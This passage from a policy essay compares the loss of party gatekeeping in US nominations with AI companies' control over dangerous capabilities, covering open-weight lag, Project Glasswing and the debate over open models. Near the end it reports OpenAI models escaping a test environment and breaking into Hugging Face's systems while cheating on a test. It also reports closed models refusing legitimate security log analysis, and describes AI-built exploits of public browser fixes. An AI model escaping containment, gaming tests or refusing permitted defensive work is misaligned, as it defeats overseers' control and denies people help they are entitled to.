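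To regain its members' trust, the Democratic Party set up the McGovern-Fraser Commission in 1969 to rethink how it chose delegates. The commission wanted clearer procedures and delegations that represented their states proportionally, and many states switched to primaries to comply. *Feeble Gatekeepers* (Albert and La Raja) reports that by 1976 voters in primaries chose 73 percent of Democratic delegates, up from 38 percent in 1968. The new delegates had to support the candidate their voters had chosen. *Voters need help* (La Raja and Rauch 2020) points out that Republicans adopted a similar system without much debate about its consequences. Party leaders gave up their veto under pressure from their own supporters, without being forced to by a court or a rival party.

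The Democrats later gave some of this power back. From 1984 they reserved 15 to 20 percent of convention seats for governors, members of Congress and other officials, known as superdelegates, who could vote as they liked. Superdelegates never overturned the voters' choice, but candidates had to take their opinions seriously. In 2016 supporters of Senator Bernie Sanders complained that superdelegates had given Hillary Clinton an unfair advantage. Two years later the party barred them from voting on the first ballot unless the result was already certain. No major-party convention has needed a second ballot since 1952, so superdelegates will ordinarily have no say.

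### The invisible primary and its failure in 2016

For decades after 1972, party leaders seemed to have lost very little control over nominations. A candidate who wanted to win primaries nationwide needed money, staff and press coverage, which were hard to get without help from donors, local politicians and friendly interest groups. The journalist Arthur Hadley called this early contest for support the invisible primary. Outsiders such as the television preacher Pat Robertson and the magazine publisher Steve Forbes ran, but none of them won.

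The best-known evidence that insiders still decided presidential nominations comes from *The Party Decides* (2008), by Marty Cohen, David Karol, Hans Noel and John Zaller. They found that party figures' public endorsements before the first state voted strongly predicted who would win the contests from 1980 to 2004, even after accounting for polls, fundraising and press coverage. This does not prove that the endorsements caused the victories, because politicians like to support a likely winner and the book covers only about ten contests.

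The theory failed badly in 2016. When Iowa held the first Republican contest, Jeb Bush had endorsements from 31 governors and members of Congress. Marco Rubio had 27, Ted Cruz had 18, and Trump had none. A few months earlier, the forecaster Nate Silver had put Trump's chance of the nomination well below 20 percent, partly because insiders did not support him. Trump came second in Iowa, then won New Hampshire and South Carolina before any sitting governor or member of Congress had endorsed him. By the summer he had almost 14 million votes. Several groups tried to free the delegates to vote for someone else, but they failed because too many Republicans thought Trump had won fairly.

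It is less clear that 2016 proved party leaders powerless. Republicans held more than 300 of these offices, so even Bush had the support of only about a tenth of the officeholders. Albert and La Raja observe that insiders can steer a nomination only when they largely agree on a candidate, and in 2016 they did not. The insiders' failure to stop Trump does not show what would have happened if they had united behind one rival in January.

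Levitsky and Ziblatt give two reasons why the invisible primary no longer kept outsiders away. The first is money from outside the party. *Citizens United*, a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, made it easier for wealthy donors to spend on a candidate's behalf, and small online donations let other candidates do without wealthy donors. The second is that cable news and social media could make a candidate famous very quickly. By one estimate, Trump received up to $2 billion worth of free coverage during the primaries. Only one outsider sought either party's nomination between 1945 and 1968, compared with eight from 1972 to 1992 and eighteen from 1996 to 2016.

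Congressional elections offer many more cases. Albert and La Raja argue that a party needs control over nominations, campaign finance and political communication, and that American parties have been losing all three. Only 9.3 percent of American adults voted in Republican congressional primaries in 2018, and 8.9 percent in Democratic ones. The average number of candidates in a House primary rose from 5.2 in 2010 to 7.3 in 2020. A candidate in such a crowded race might win with 20 or 30 percent of a small vote, which makes primaries attractive targets for organised groups. The conservative group Club for Growth Action spent $47.5 million on Republican primaries in 2022. Albert and La Raja also report that the most active Republican primary voters are unusually hostile to elites and to compromise, but only 18 such voters answered some of the questions.

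Rauch and La Raja (2017) studied the groups themselves in *Re-engineering politicians*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. They interviewed activists and party officials and, with a professional association, surveyed political consultants. Of the consultants who replied, 79 percent said outside groups had become more important in recruiting and training candidates over the previous five to ten years. Sixty-one percent said candidates had less experience of public office than before, and 71 percent said more of them had strong ideological views. Only about 4 percent of the consultants on the mailing list replied (280 of 6,330), and people who make their living from conventional campaigns may be quick to find fault with amateurs.

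More consultants said the parties' own role in recruiting candidates had stayed the same than said it had grown or shrunk. If they are right, a gatekeeper can lose influence without changing what it does, because others offer a way around it. Money shifted in a similar way. Rauch and La Raja found that business groups' share of the money from political committees in competitive congressional primaries fell from 62 percent in 1990 to just over 20 percent by 2017. Business groups mostly supported moderate incumbents. Many of the new groups wanted to replace those incumbents, and some worked mainly in safe seats, where the party spent little and winning the primary was enough to win the seat.

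### Reasons to doubt the story of decline

The leaders' veto also kept people out unfairly. Women, minorities and the poor had almost no say when leaders chose candidates. Protect Democracy's *How did we get here* (2023) adds that white supremacists controlled the Democratic Party in the South from the late nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, and ran one-party states that were authoritarian in practice. Competition from Republicans, which these gatekeepers could not keep out for ever, helped to make the region more democratic.

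Party gatekeeping also did not decline steadily. Jewitt and Masket (2019) examined every change that state parties had made to their presidential nomination rules since 1976. In a typical four-year cycle, between five and ten state parties switched between primaries and caucuses, which are local meetings that fewer people attend. A similar number changed whether independent voters could take part. State parties restricted participation almost as often as they widened it, and voters did not revolt. But the largest tightening came between 2012 and 2016, when nine states closed off their Republican contests. Trump won the 2016 nomination, so keeping some voters out did not restore party leaders' veto.

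Democratic leaders still managed to coordinate behind one candidate in 2020. La Raja and Rauch had warned that January that a faction could capture the Democratic contest, as one had captured the Republican contest in 2016. Sanders won the most votes in each of the first three states. At the end of February, Joe Biden won South Carolina after Jim Clyburn, the state's most influential Democrat, endorsed him. Two other moderates, Pete Buttigieg and Amy Klobuchar, then withdrew and endorsed Biden just before 14 states voted on the same day. Biden won ten of them, less than a week after Clyburn's endorsement. However, Democrats were unusually united by their wish to defeat Trump, and coordinating also required ambitious politicians to give up their own campaigns.

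The contrast with 2016 supports those who blame leaders' choices more than the rules. Schlozman and Rosenfeld argue in *The Hollow Parties* that Republican insiders so feared a backlash from voters and conservative media that they did not endorse anyone or take other decisive action in time. Levitsky and Ziblatt similarly criticize how Republican leaders acted after Trump became the nominee. On the eve of the election, the *Washington Post* listed 78 Republicans who had publicly endorsed Clinton. Only one held elected office, and he was about to retire. In France the following year, the defeated conservative candidate, François Fillon, asked his supporters to vote for Emmanuel Macron against the far right, and about half of them did.

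Schlozman and Rosenfeld nevertheless think that courage alone would have achieved little, because many Republican voters no longer respected their leaders' advice. Rauch and La Raja reached a similar conclusion about parties in general. They wrote that parties could legally go back to choosing candidates in private but lacked the moral authority to do it.

### Five causes and what they predict about AI companies

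These accounts contain five separate causes of decline, and AI companies could be vulnerable to some but not others. Each cause leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

Party leaders lost their formal veto when new rules bound delegates to the voters' choice. An AI company would lose its veto if a law, a court order or a government demand obliged it to serve a customer it wanted to refuse. If AI companies follow the same course, at least one leading developer or compute provider should receive such an order within a few years and obey it. The prediction fails if companies turn down powerful customers, including government agencies, and their refusals stand under successive governments. Since party leaders gave up their veto themselves, a developer's choice to publish the weights of its most capable model would also support the prediction.

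Candidates also found other sources of money, although money did not guarantee success. Steve Forbes had plenty in 1996 and still lost the Republican nomination. For AI developers, the closest equivalents to money are investment and computing power. On this reasoning, actors that the main suppliers refuse will increasingly get these from other sources, perhaps small cloud companies, foreign chipmakers or smugglers, and a refusal will set them back less each year. Researchers could test this by following developers that the main suppliers had turned away and measuring how far they fell behind. If the delay stayed the same or grew over several years, the prediction would be wrong. A few cases of successful smuggling would not confirm it.

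New media let candidates reach the public without going through their party, and open-weight models similarly let users get around a developer's refusal. If control over AI erodes for the same reason, abilities that leading developers withhold from the public should keep appearing in downloadable models within months, as general capabilities do now, and the delay should not lengthen. It would be strong evidence against this prediction if every closed developer restricted a particular hacking ability and no downloadable model matched it for three years, even though other developers had tried to build it.

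AI companies could lose some of their control over who deploys advanced AI if the public stopped seeing their refusals as legitimate, even if they kept every legal right to refuse customers. A company that refuses a customer for safety reasons may also be protecting its own profits, especially if the customer is a competitor. As refusals affect more people, the public and politicians may come to see them as self-serving, and companies may stop refusing to avoid the criticism. Evidence that companies had dropped safety restrictions after public complaints, without any change in the risk, would support this prediction. It would fail if companies kept up unpopular refusals for years and most people continued to accept their right to make them.

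The last cause is the insider who backs an outsider and expects to control him, as Giolitti and von Papen did. In the AI industry, this would be a company that accepts a customer its rivals have refused, trusting that contract terms and monitoring will prevent any harm. If this view is right, when one company turns down a valuable customer on safety grounds, another will soon accept that customer. The prediction fails if rivals repeatedly decline such customers too, even when they would pay billions of dollars. There is some reason to expect AI companies to do worse than party leaders here, because a company loses a sale when it refuses a customer. Party leaders usually had a selfish reason to be cautious, since backing an extremist risked losing the election.

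The causes probably have more effect together than separately. Party leaders lost their formal veto in 1972, but the first president who had never held public office or a senior military post was not elected until 2016, after insiders had also lost control of money and media. For most of those 44 years, someone who looked only at the winners could have concluded that gatekeeping still worked. AI companies' control could likewise look secure for some time after one of the conditions it depends on has gone, if the others remain. But one prediction coming true would not show that control as a whole has collapsed.

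### Where the comparison breaks down

The 1972 reforms let millions of voters choose party nominees, and party leaders could not limit the supply of votes. Control over the training of frontier models has a physical basis that party leaders' control lacked, because training requires advanced chips, which are scarce. A government could order a company to sell to more customers, but the order would not increase the number of chips. The comparison fits finished models much better, because copies of a downloadable model are not scarce.

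Only one person can win a party's presidential nomination, which also made gatekeeping easier. Party leaders could refuse Ford just by nominating somebody else, and in 2020 Democrats could stop Sanders by uniting behind Biden. An AI company can give many actors access at once, so serving a responsible one does not keep a reckless one out.

An outsider seeking a party's nomination also needed approval from more gatekeepers than someone seeking an AI capability does. Before 1972 an outsider needed support from leaders who together controlled a majority of delegates. If eleven leaders controlled equal shares, an extremist would need at least six of them. If each leader independently had a one-in-ten chance of supporting the extremist, the chance of getting six or more would be about 0.03 percent. The criminal group needed only one of ten equally cautious companies, so it had about a 65 percent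 chance of success. In this respect AI companies start from a weaker position than party leaders did, at least for any capability that several of them sell.

Parties can sometimes reverse their mistakes. A party that regrets a nomination can choose someone else four years later and tighten its rules in the meantime, as the Democrats did when they created superdelegates. Some mistakes last much longer, as they did in Italy and Germany, but even there the politicians had a chance to change course before they handed over power. A compute provider has that chance for as long as it controls the machines, because it can cut off a customer that turns out to be dangerous, much as Svinhufvud banned a movement to which he had once offered cabinet posts. A developer loses that chance once it publishes a model's weights.

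## The view that refusal only buys time, and that the time is useful

Some researchers expect control over any particular capability to be temporary, but still want developers to refuse risky customers. They think defenders can use the delay to repair software, build up supplies and plan for attacks. Whether they are right depends on how long the delay lasts and how much defenders get done in that time.

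### Why control over a capability expires

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how capabilities spread. A developer who spends *i* dollars on training compute gets performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ, so the same money buys a better model each year.

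This has two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, so more actors can afford it. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that developers get more performance from the same budget. Those with the largest budgets therefore tend to stay ahead, and they usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

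An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose that training a model that can break into hospital networks unaided costs $1.6 billion in year 0, and that costs fall fourfold each year, as Amodei guessed. A large developer spends $400 million on each model, a mid-sized company $25 million and a small group $400,000.

| Year | Cost of training a model with the capability | Who can afford it | What the large developer's current model would have cost in year 0 |
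|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.6 billion | Nobody | $400 million |
| 1 | $400 million | The large developer | $1.6 billion |
| 3 | $25 million | The mid-sized company too | $25.6 billion |
| 6 | $0.4 million | The small group too | $1.6 trillion |

Hospitals have two years after the large developer's discovery before the mid-sized company makes the same one, and five years before the small group does. The large developer keeps advancing during that time, as the last column shows.

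The example uses three assumptions from Pilz and colleagues, who later relax them all: budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and actors use only models they have trained themselves. If the large developer doubled its spending every year, it would reach the capability after eight months instead of twelve, and hospitals would gain four months. But if the mid-sized company published its weights in year 3, the small group would have the capability three years early. Publication explains why the real open-weight lag is months rather than five years.

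The performance effect also gives defenders a better model than attackers have. A leading developer could use its newest model to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. That advantage shrinks if a task has a ceiling beyond which better models don't help, although a rich developer could still run far more copies.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the delay between a frontier model and its widely available equivalents an adaptation buffer. She was replying to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that proposed keeping dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking chips, securing weights and adding safeguards.

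Toner thinks this plan would soon fail because the cost of reaching any fixed capability keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Governments could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up inspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective as the amount of hardware needed fell.

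Toner does support short delays, and sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide access to a capability, or researchers can predict it sooner so that preparation starts earlier. Preparation against cyberattacks might include training the operators of power and water systems, building the best models into common security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She says she is no expert in security and that these are only examples.

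Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make the same case more generally. As more developers build advanced AI, it gets harder to control which systems exist and who has them. They therefore want society to also reduce the harm a given capability does once it has spread to a given extent.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, applies the idea to hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones as preparation time for defenders who have access to the closed models. In July 2026 AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Defenders without access have the same time to prepare but weaker tools, so the value of the delay depends partly on who gets access from the developer.

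### What Project Glasswing achieved

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and tried to use the delay to help defenders. The model could find software flaws and build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic offered it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations and committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

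Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join the project, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. That brought the total to about 200. The announcement also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools.

The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws in a single release after testing the model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. One of the bugs described in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) had escaped automated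 testing for years.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and by late May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and found that 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies using a related Anthropic product on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which suggests that having paid staff who control the code helps a great deal.

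The figures had barely improved by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record and only 217 fixes. In the previous two months Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, considers this a staggering failure.

The count makes the programme look worse than it was, because most of the findings were candidates that no maintainer had yet received. The breakdown in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) implies that maintainers had received about 5,100 of the listed flaws and fixed about 4 percent of those. The record is also incomplete. VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the record. The record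 covers the open-source scan, not everything that partners repaired in their own products, and Mozilla alone made 271 fixes, more than the record's total.

Even so, 4 percent is very low, partly because of the poor quality of the reports. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and rejected 19 as not being security flaws. Anthropic had begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to take them, because its own reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October.

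VulnCheck also notes that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if early repairs had succeeded, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerated.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Glasswing began. In late September an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concluded that malicious actors now had access to models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may not have equalled Mythos Preview, since Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it more than four months behind the closed frontier. Staged release therefore gave some well-staffed companies at least four months to repair their software, but much of the open-source code that everyone relies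 on still had known, unrepaired flaws when the head start ended.

### Fixes that attackers can read

A defender with plenty of staff can still leave users exposed. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can use this interval, known as the patch gap, to study the fix and identify the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3, which exploited this gap. The test covered all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. With each one, a malicious web page could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

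The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest success took 12 hours. The cost of about $1,000 per version excludes preparation. In total, the Firefox work cost more than $100,000, including preliminary trials and a realistic test environment. A criminal group would have to do some of that work once, and could then attack each new release cheaply. A similar effort against Google's Chrome browser, which also cost about $100,000, failed.

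Defenders had months of warning about what an open-weight model might soon do, because Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview had built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes. Mozilla had made unusually good use of its early access to Mythos Preview. It was still vulnerable in the autumn because every fix opens a new patch gap, however many old flaws a company has already repaired. Publishing hundreds of fixes can even give attackers more to study.

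To close the gap, companies would need to permanently change how they release software. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. But a fix published just after one update could wait seven days for the next, so an attacker who needed two days to build an attack would have five days to use it. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

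Organisations must then install the update. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, reports that the median time to fully resolve flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting has risen from 32 days to 43. On average, attackers begin using a newly disclosed flaw in less than a day. Aspen Digital concludes that the US government should spend less effort restricting models and more giving critical infrastructure operators tools, training and people to check the results.

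### Software takes weeks, biology can take years

Software is probably the easiest case for defenders. Anthropic found that maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw, although that average leaves out flaws they hadn't yet fixed. Once a fix exists, a company can copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. A delay of four to seven months leaves time for both steps, at least for a browser that updates itself. But a hospital may have scanners whose manufacturer no longer supplies updates, and replacing those could take years.

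Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that attackers have had the advantage until now because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have lacked the tools to search all their code. Better models could give defenders those tools. However, Mozilla's large repair effort in the spring missed a second, unpublished flaw that the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on. Mozilla fixed it only after Ament and colleagues reported it.

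Medical defences take much longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised a vaccine that December. It was the fastest vaccine development in history, but it still took longer than the current open-weight lag. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Making and delivering doses took more time, and about half the world's people had not had a full course by the end of 2021. Developers also knew which virus they were fighting, whereas someone who learns only that an AI model could help to design a new pathogen does not yet know what the vaccine should target.

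A better model may not help enough either. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had designed with a weaker one. There would also be no delay to use if a dangerous biological capability first appeared in a model that needed little training compute, because the richest developers would have no head start. AlphaFold, a specialised model for protein structures, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a general language model from the same year.

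Defenders have one advantage in biology. A hacker can run an attack on an ordinary computer, but someone making a pathogen needs laboratory equipment, materials and often synthetic DNA, whose suppliers can also refuse to sell. The preparations Toner lists for biology include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Governments could arrange some of the screening and stockpiling within months, but the drugs would probably take years.

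The case for buying time is therefore much stronger for software than for biology. Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may have to stop some capabilities that strongly favour attackers from spreading at all. Delay would not be enough for these capabilities, and long-term control would face all the difficulties that Toner describes.

### When short delays add up

Supporters can reply that defenders will get many delays. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leading developers discover a new dangerous hacking capability every six months, and that open-weight models match each one six months later. A hospital group needs 18 months to replace its old systems. One six-month delay is too short, but the group could finish the work over three. Open-weight models would match the first two capabilities before then, leaving the group exposed to those for part of the time. It would be ready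 for the third and later ones, as long as the new systems protected against them.

Each further delay makes the group safer only if defenders use it to prepare, and if some of that preparation still helps against the next threat. If the group started work only when a threat appeared and stopped when it passed, it would be no safer after ten delays than after one. Faster updates, reliable backups and factories that can switch between vaccines remain useful from one threat to the next, whereas fixing a single flaw removes it permanently but does little about the next one.

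Very short delays may achieve almost nothing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it. Maintainers take about that long, on average, to fix one serious flaw, which leaves no time for users to install the fix. Longer delays also have limited value when too few people are available to check and fix flaws. Anthropic's reviewers had checked about a fifth of their candidate flaws after six months, so hiring more reviewers and paying maintainers might have protected more software than refusing access for a seventh month.

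Toner herself doubts that even well-used delays would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived together. She also worries that someone might discover a technique that made already published models much better at hacking. That would end the delay without warning, and no developer could extend it by refusing customers.

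## The view that wide access is safer than control by a few

Many supporters of open-weight models doubt the assumption, made by people who want to buy time, that a delay is worth having while it lasts. A developer that withholds a model from criminals usually withholds it from most hospitals too, and a company could abuse the power to decide who may use an important technology. If these supporters are right, society would be worse off if gatekeepers kept control for years than if they lost it.

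### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the Trump administration was soon considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter urging American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The companies did not mention China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*.

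The signatories accept that developers cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibition. Attackers can breach closed models too, and a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few closed models supply most advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many researchers look for a model's weaknesses and build safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software, and they give defenders tools comparable to the attackers'. They also increase competition, which lowers prices. The signatories also warn that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. That seems plausible, because the best open-weight models are already Chinese, and people would probably keep downloading them if American developers stopped publishing weights.

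The argument about single points of failure works better for accidents than for misuse. Suppose 1,000 hospitals rely on AI, and each model has a 5 percent chance of failing badly in a given year. If the hospitals all use one model, there is a 5 percent chance that it fails in all of them at once. If they divide equally among 20 models that fail independently, the chance of that is practically zero, but the chance that at least one model fails rises to 64 percent. This trade is good for hospitals, because if one model fails, the 950 hospitals using other models could help the 50 affected. But if the failure is a broken safeguard, the trade is bad, because a criminal group needs only one model with a broken safeguard.

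Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, did not sign at first but did so that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX, AMD, Intel and CoreWeave. Anthropic did not sign, and Apple and Oracle were not on the list.

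The signatories include the three largest cloud companies, the leading designer of AI chips, GitHub and Hugging Face, so most of the companies that could refuse to host or run open-weight models have publicly defended those models. That makes them unlikely to jointly refuse to handle open weights unless a law requires it, though signing doesn't commit them to publishing a model or accepting a customer.

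### Brittle controls and resilient societies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more academic case for wide access. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and doubt that it will soon become a superintelligence that people cannot control. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences for developers and bans on open weights.

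Like Toner, they expect such policies to be hard to enforce, and they also worry about what happens if enforcement fails. A society that relies on keeping AI away from attackers has little else to protect it if someone leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one. Concentration could make the damage worse, because a flaw in a model exposes every application that runs on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Safety research would also suffer, because only employees of a few companies would have the deep access to models that it needs.

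Narayanan and Kapoor would instead build resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they propose AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws in those systems. They would also add tracking of dangerous materials to the DNA screening that Toner favours as a defence against biological attacks. These measures would help whether or not AI was the source of the threat.

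Open releases are more controversial, and Narayanan and Kapoor put them in a separate category. They concede that wide access would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. They therefore recommend only cautious support for open releases and readiness to change course, although changing course would not recall weights already published. They also advise governments to prefer policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. By their own account, open releases fail that test. Restrictions also fail it, because they concentrate the market for no good reason if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

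Many people inside the industry take the more alarming possibility seriously. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a request to the US government published four days after the companies' letter and signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

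Like Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their 2026 essay that restrictions tend to grow. A government that wants a longer delay than chip controls can provide will have to restrict open weights, then access to closed models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They ask anyone who proposes such controls to say in advance where the restrictions would end. But they do not oppose every restriction. They call chip export controls a modest intervention and think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

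They acknowledge the main weakness of their proposal, which is that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. The US federal government is not good at providing these, whereas a president can quickly give an order to a few AI companies. Open-weight models will keep spreading whether or not hospitals have replaced their old equipment, so wide access could arrive without the resilience that is supposed to make it safe.

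### The danger from gatekeepers themselves

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent power from becoming too concentrated (*Media Monitor*, 2026). A company that can refuse criminals can also refuse competitors, critics or whole countries. A government that can give the company orders gains the same power, and in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Someone who has already downloaded an open model can keep using it without anyone's permission.

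*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) draws on work with activists at the Human Rights Foundation. Gladstein imagines a dissident using AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses a closed model, the developer can read what she types, and a government can demand the records or a spy can steal them. Closed services also generally require a card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian governments don't have. She can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on her own computer.

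However, Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal assistants that activists need. A frontier-sized model needs more chips than most activists own. If they rent the chips, the compute provider can cut them off or give their records to the authorities. Publishing the weights of the largest models therefore shifts some power from developers to compute providers rather than giving it all to users. An authoritarian government can also download the same model and has far more computers to run it on. Gladstein answers that such governments already use AI for surveillance and censorship, so activists need it to have any chance against them.

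This objection to gatekeeping gets stronger if gatekeeping works well, whereas most others get weaker. A company that could exclude people for decades would have far more lasting power over them than one whose refusals lasted only three months. The party leaders who ran one-party states in the American South also had durable control, and they used it to keep Black citizens out of politics.

### Amodei's reply

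Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition. But it would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

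Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government, probably China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. Whether that government publishes its models makes little difference to this danger, since it could secretly train the most dangerous one for its army. He worries less, but still seriously, about people using AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones for such attacks, because developers cannot monitor their use or withdraw them.

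He proposes three measures. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop smuggling. It should also act against large-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones but not past them. Finally, all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests before release for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

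The two sides disagree less about distillation than the public argument suggested. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a common technique, but both they and Amodei support targeted legal action against unlawful copying of closed models.

A mandatory test is only a warning if the developer may still publish the weights of a model that fails. Otherwise it is a ban on that model, though one based on evidence about what the model can do. American tests also cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and he hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too.

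### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The letter's signatories expect broad access to help defenders. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to benefit more from it. Each could be right about a different kind of software, as another example with invented numbers shows.

Equal access to a model favours whichever side acts faster on what it finds. Suppose a model can find 80 flaws in a hospital's software. If the software's maker uses the model first and fixes all 80, a criminal group gains nothing from using the same model. If the maker fixes only 4 percent of them, about the share that maintainers fixed after Anthropic scanned open-source software, the group can still exploit the other 77.

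Kapoor and Narayanan think that defenders have historically had the advantage. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws faster than people can. Software makers adopted these tools and benefited from knowing their own code. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the older tools mostly find flaws, and an attacker usually still needs skill to turn a flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 did this step itself in Epoch AI's test on Firefox. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that attackers briefly had the advantage in the early days of the internet, and that teenagers brought down major websites.

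A break-in at Hugging Face in July supports the letter's argument about defence. OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on the test. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack logs with closed models, which refused for security reasons, so it used open models that it could run itself. A developer could avoid blocking legitimate defenders in this way by approving them in advance, but it would have to approve the right organisations before anyone attacked them.

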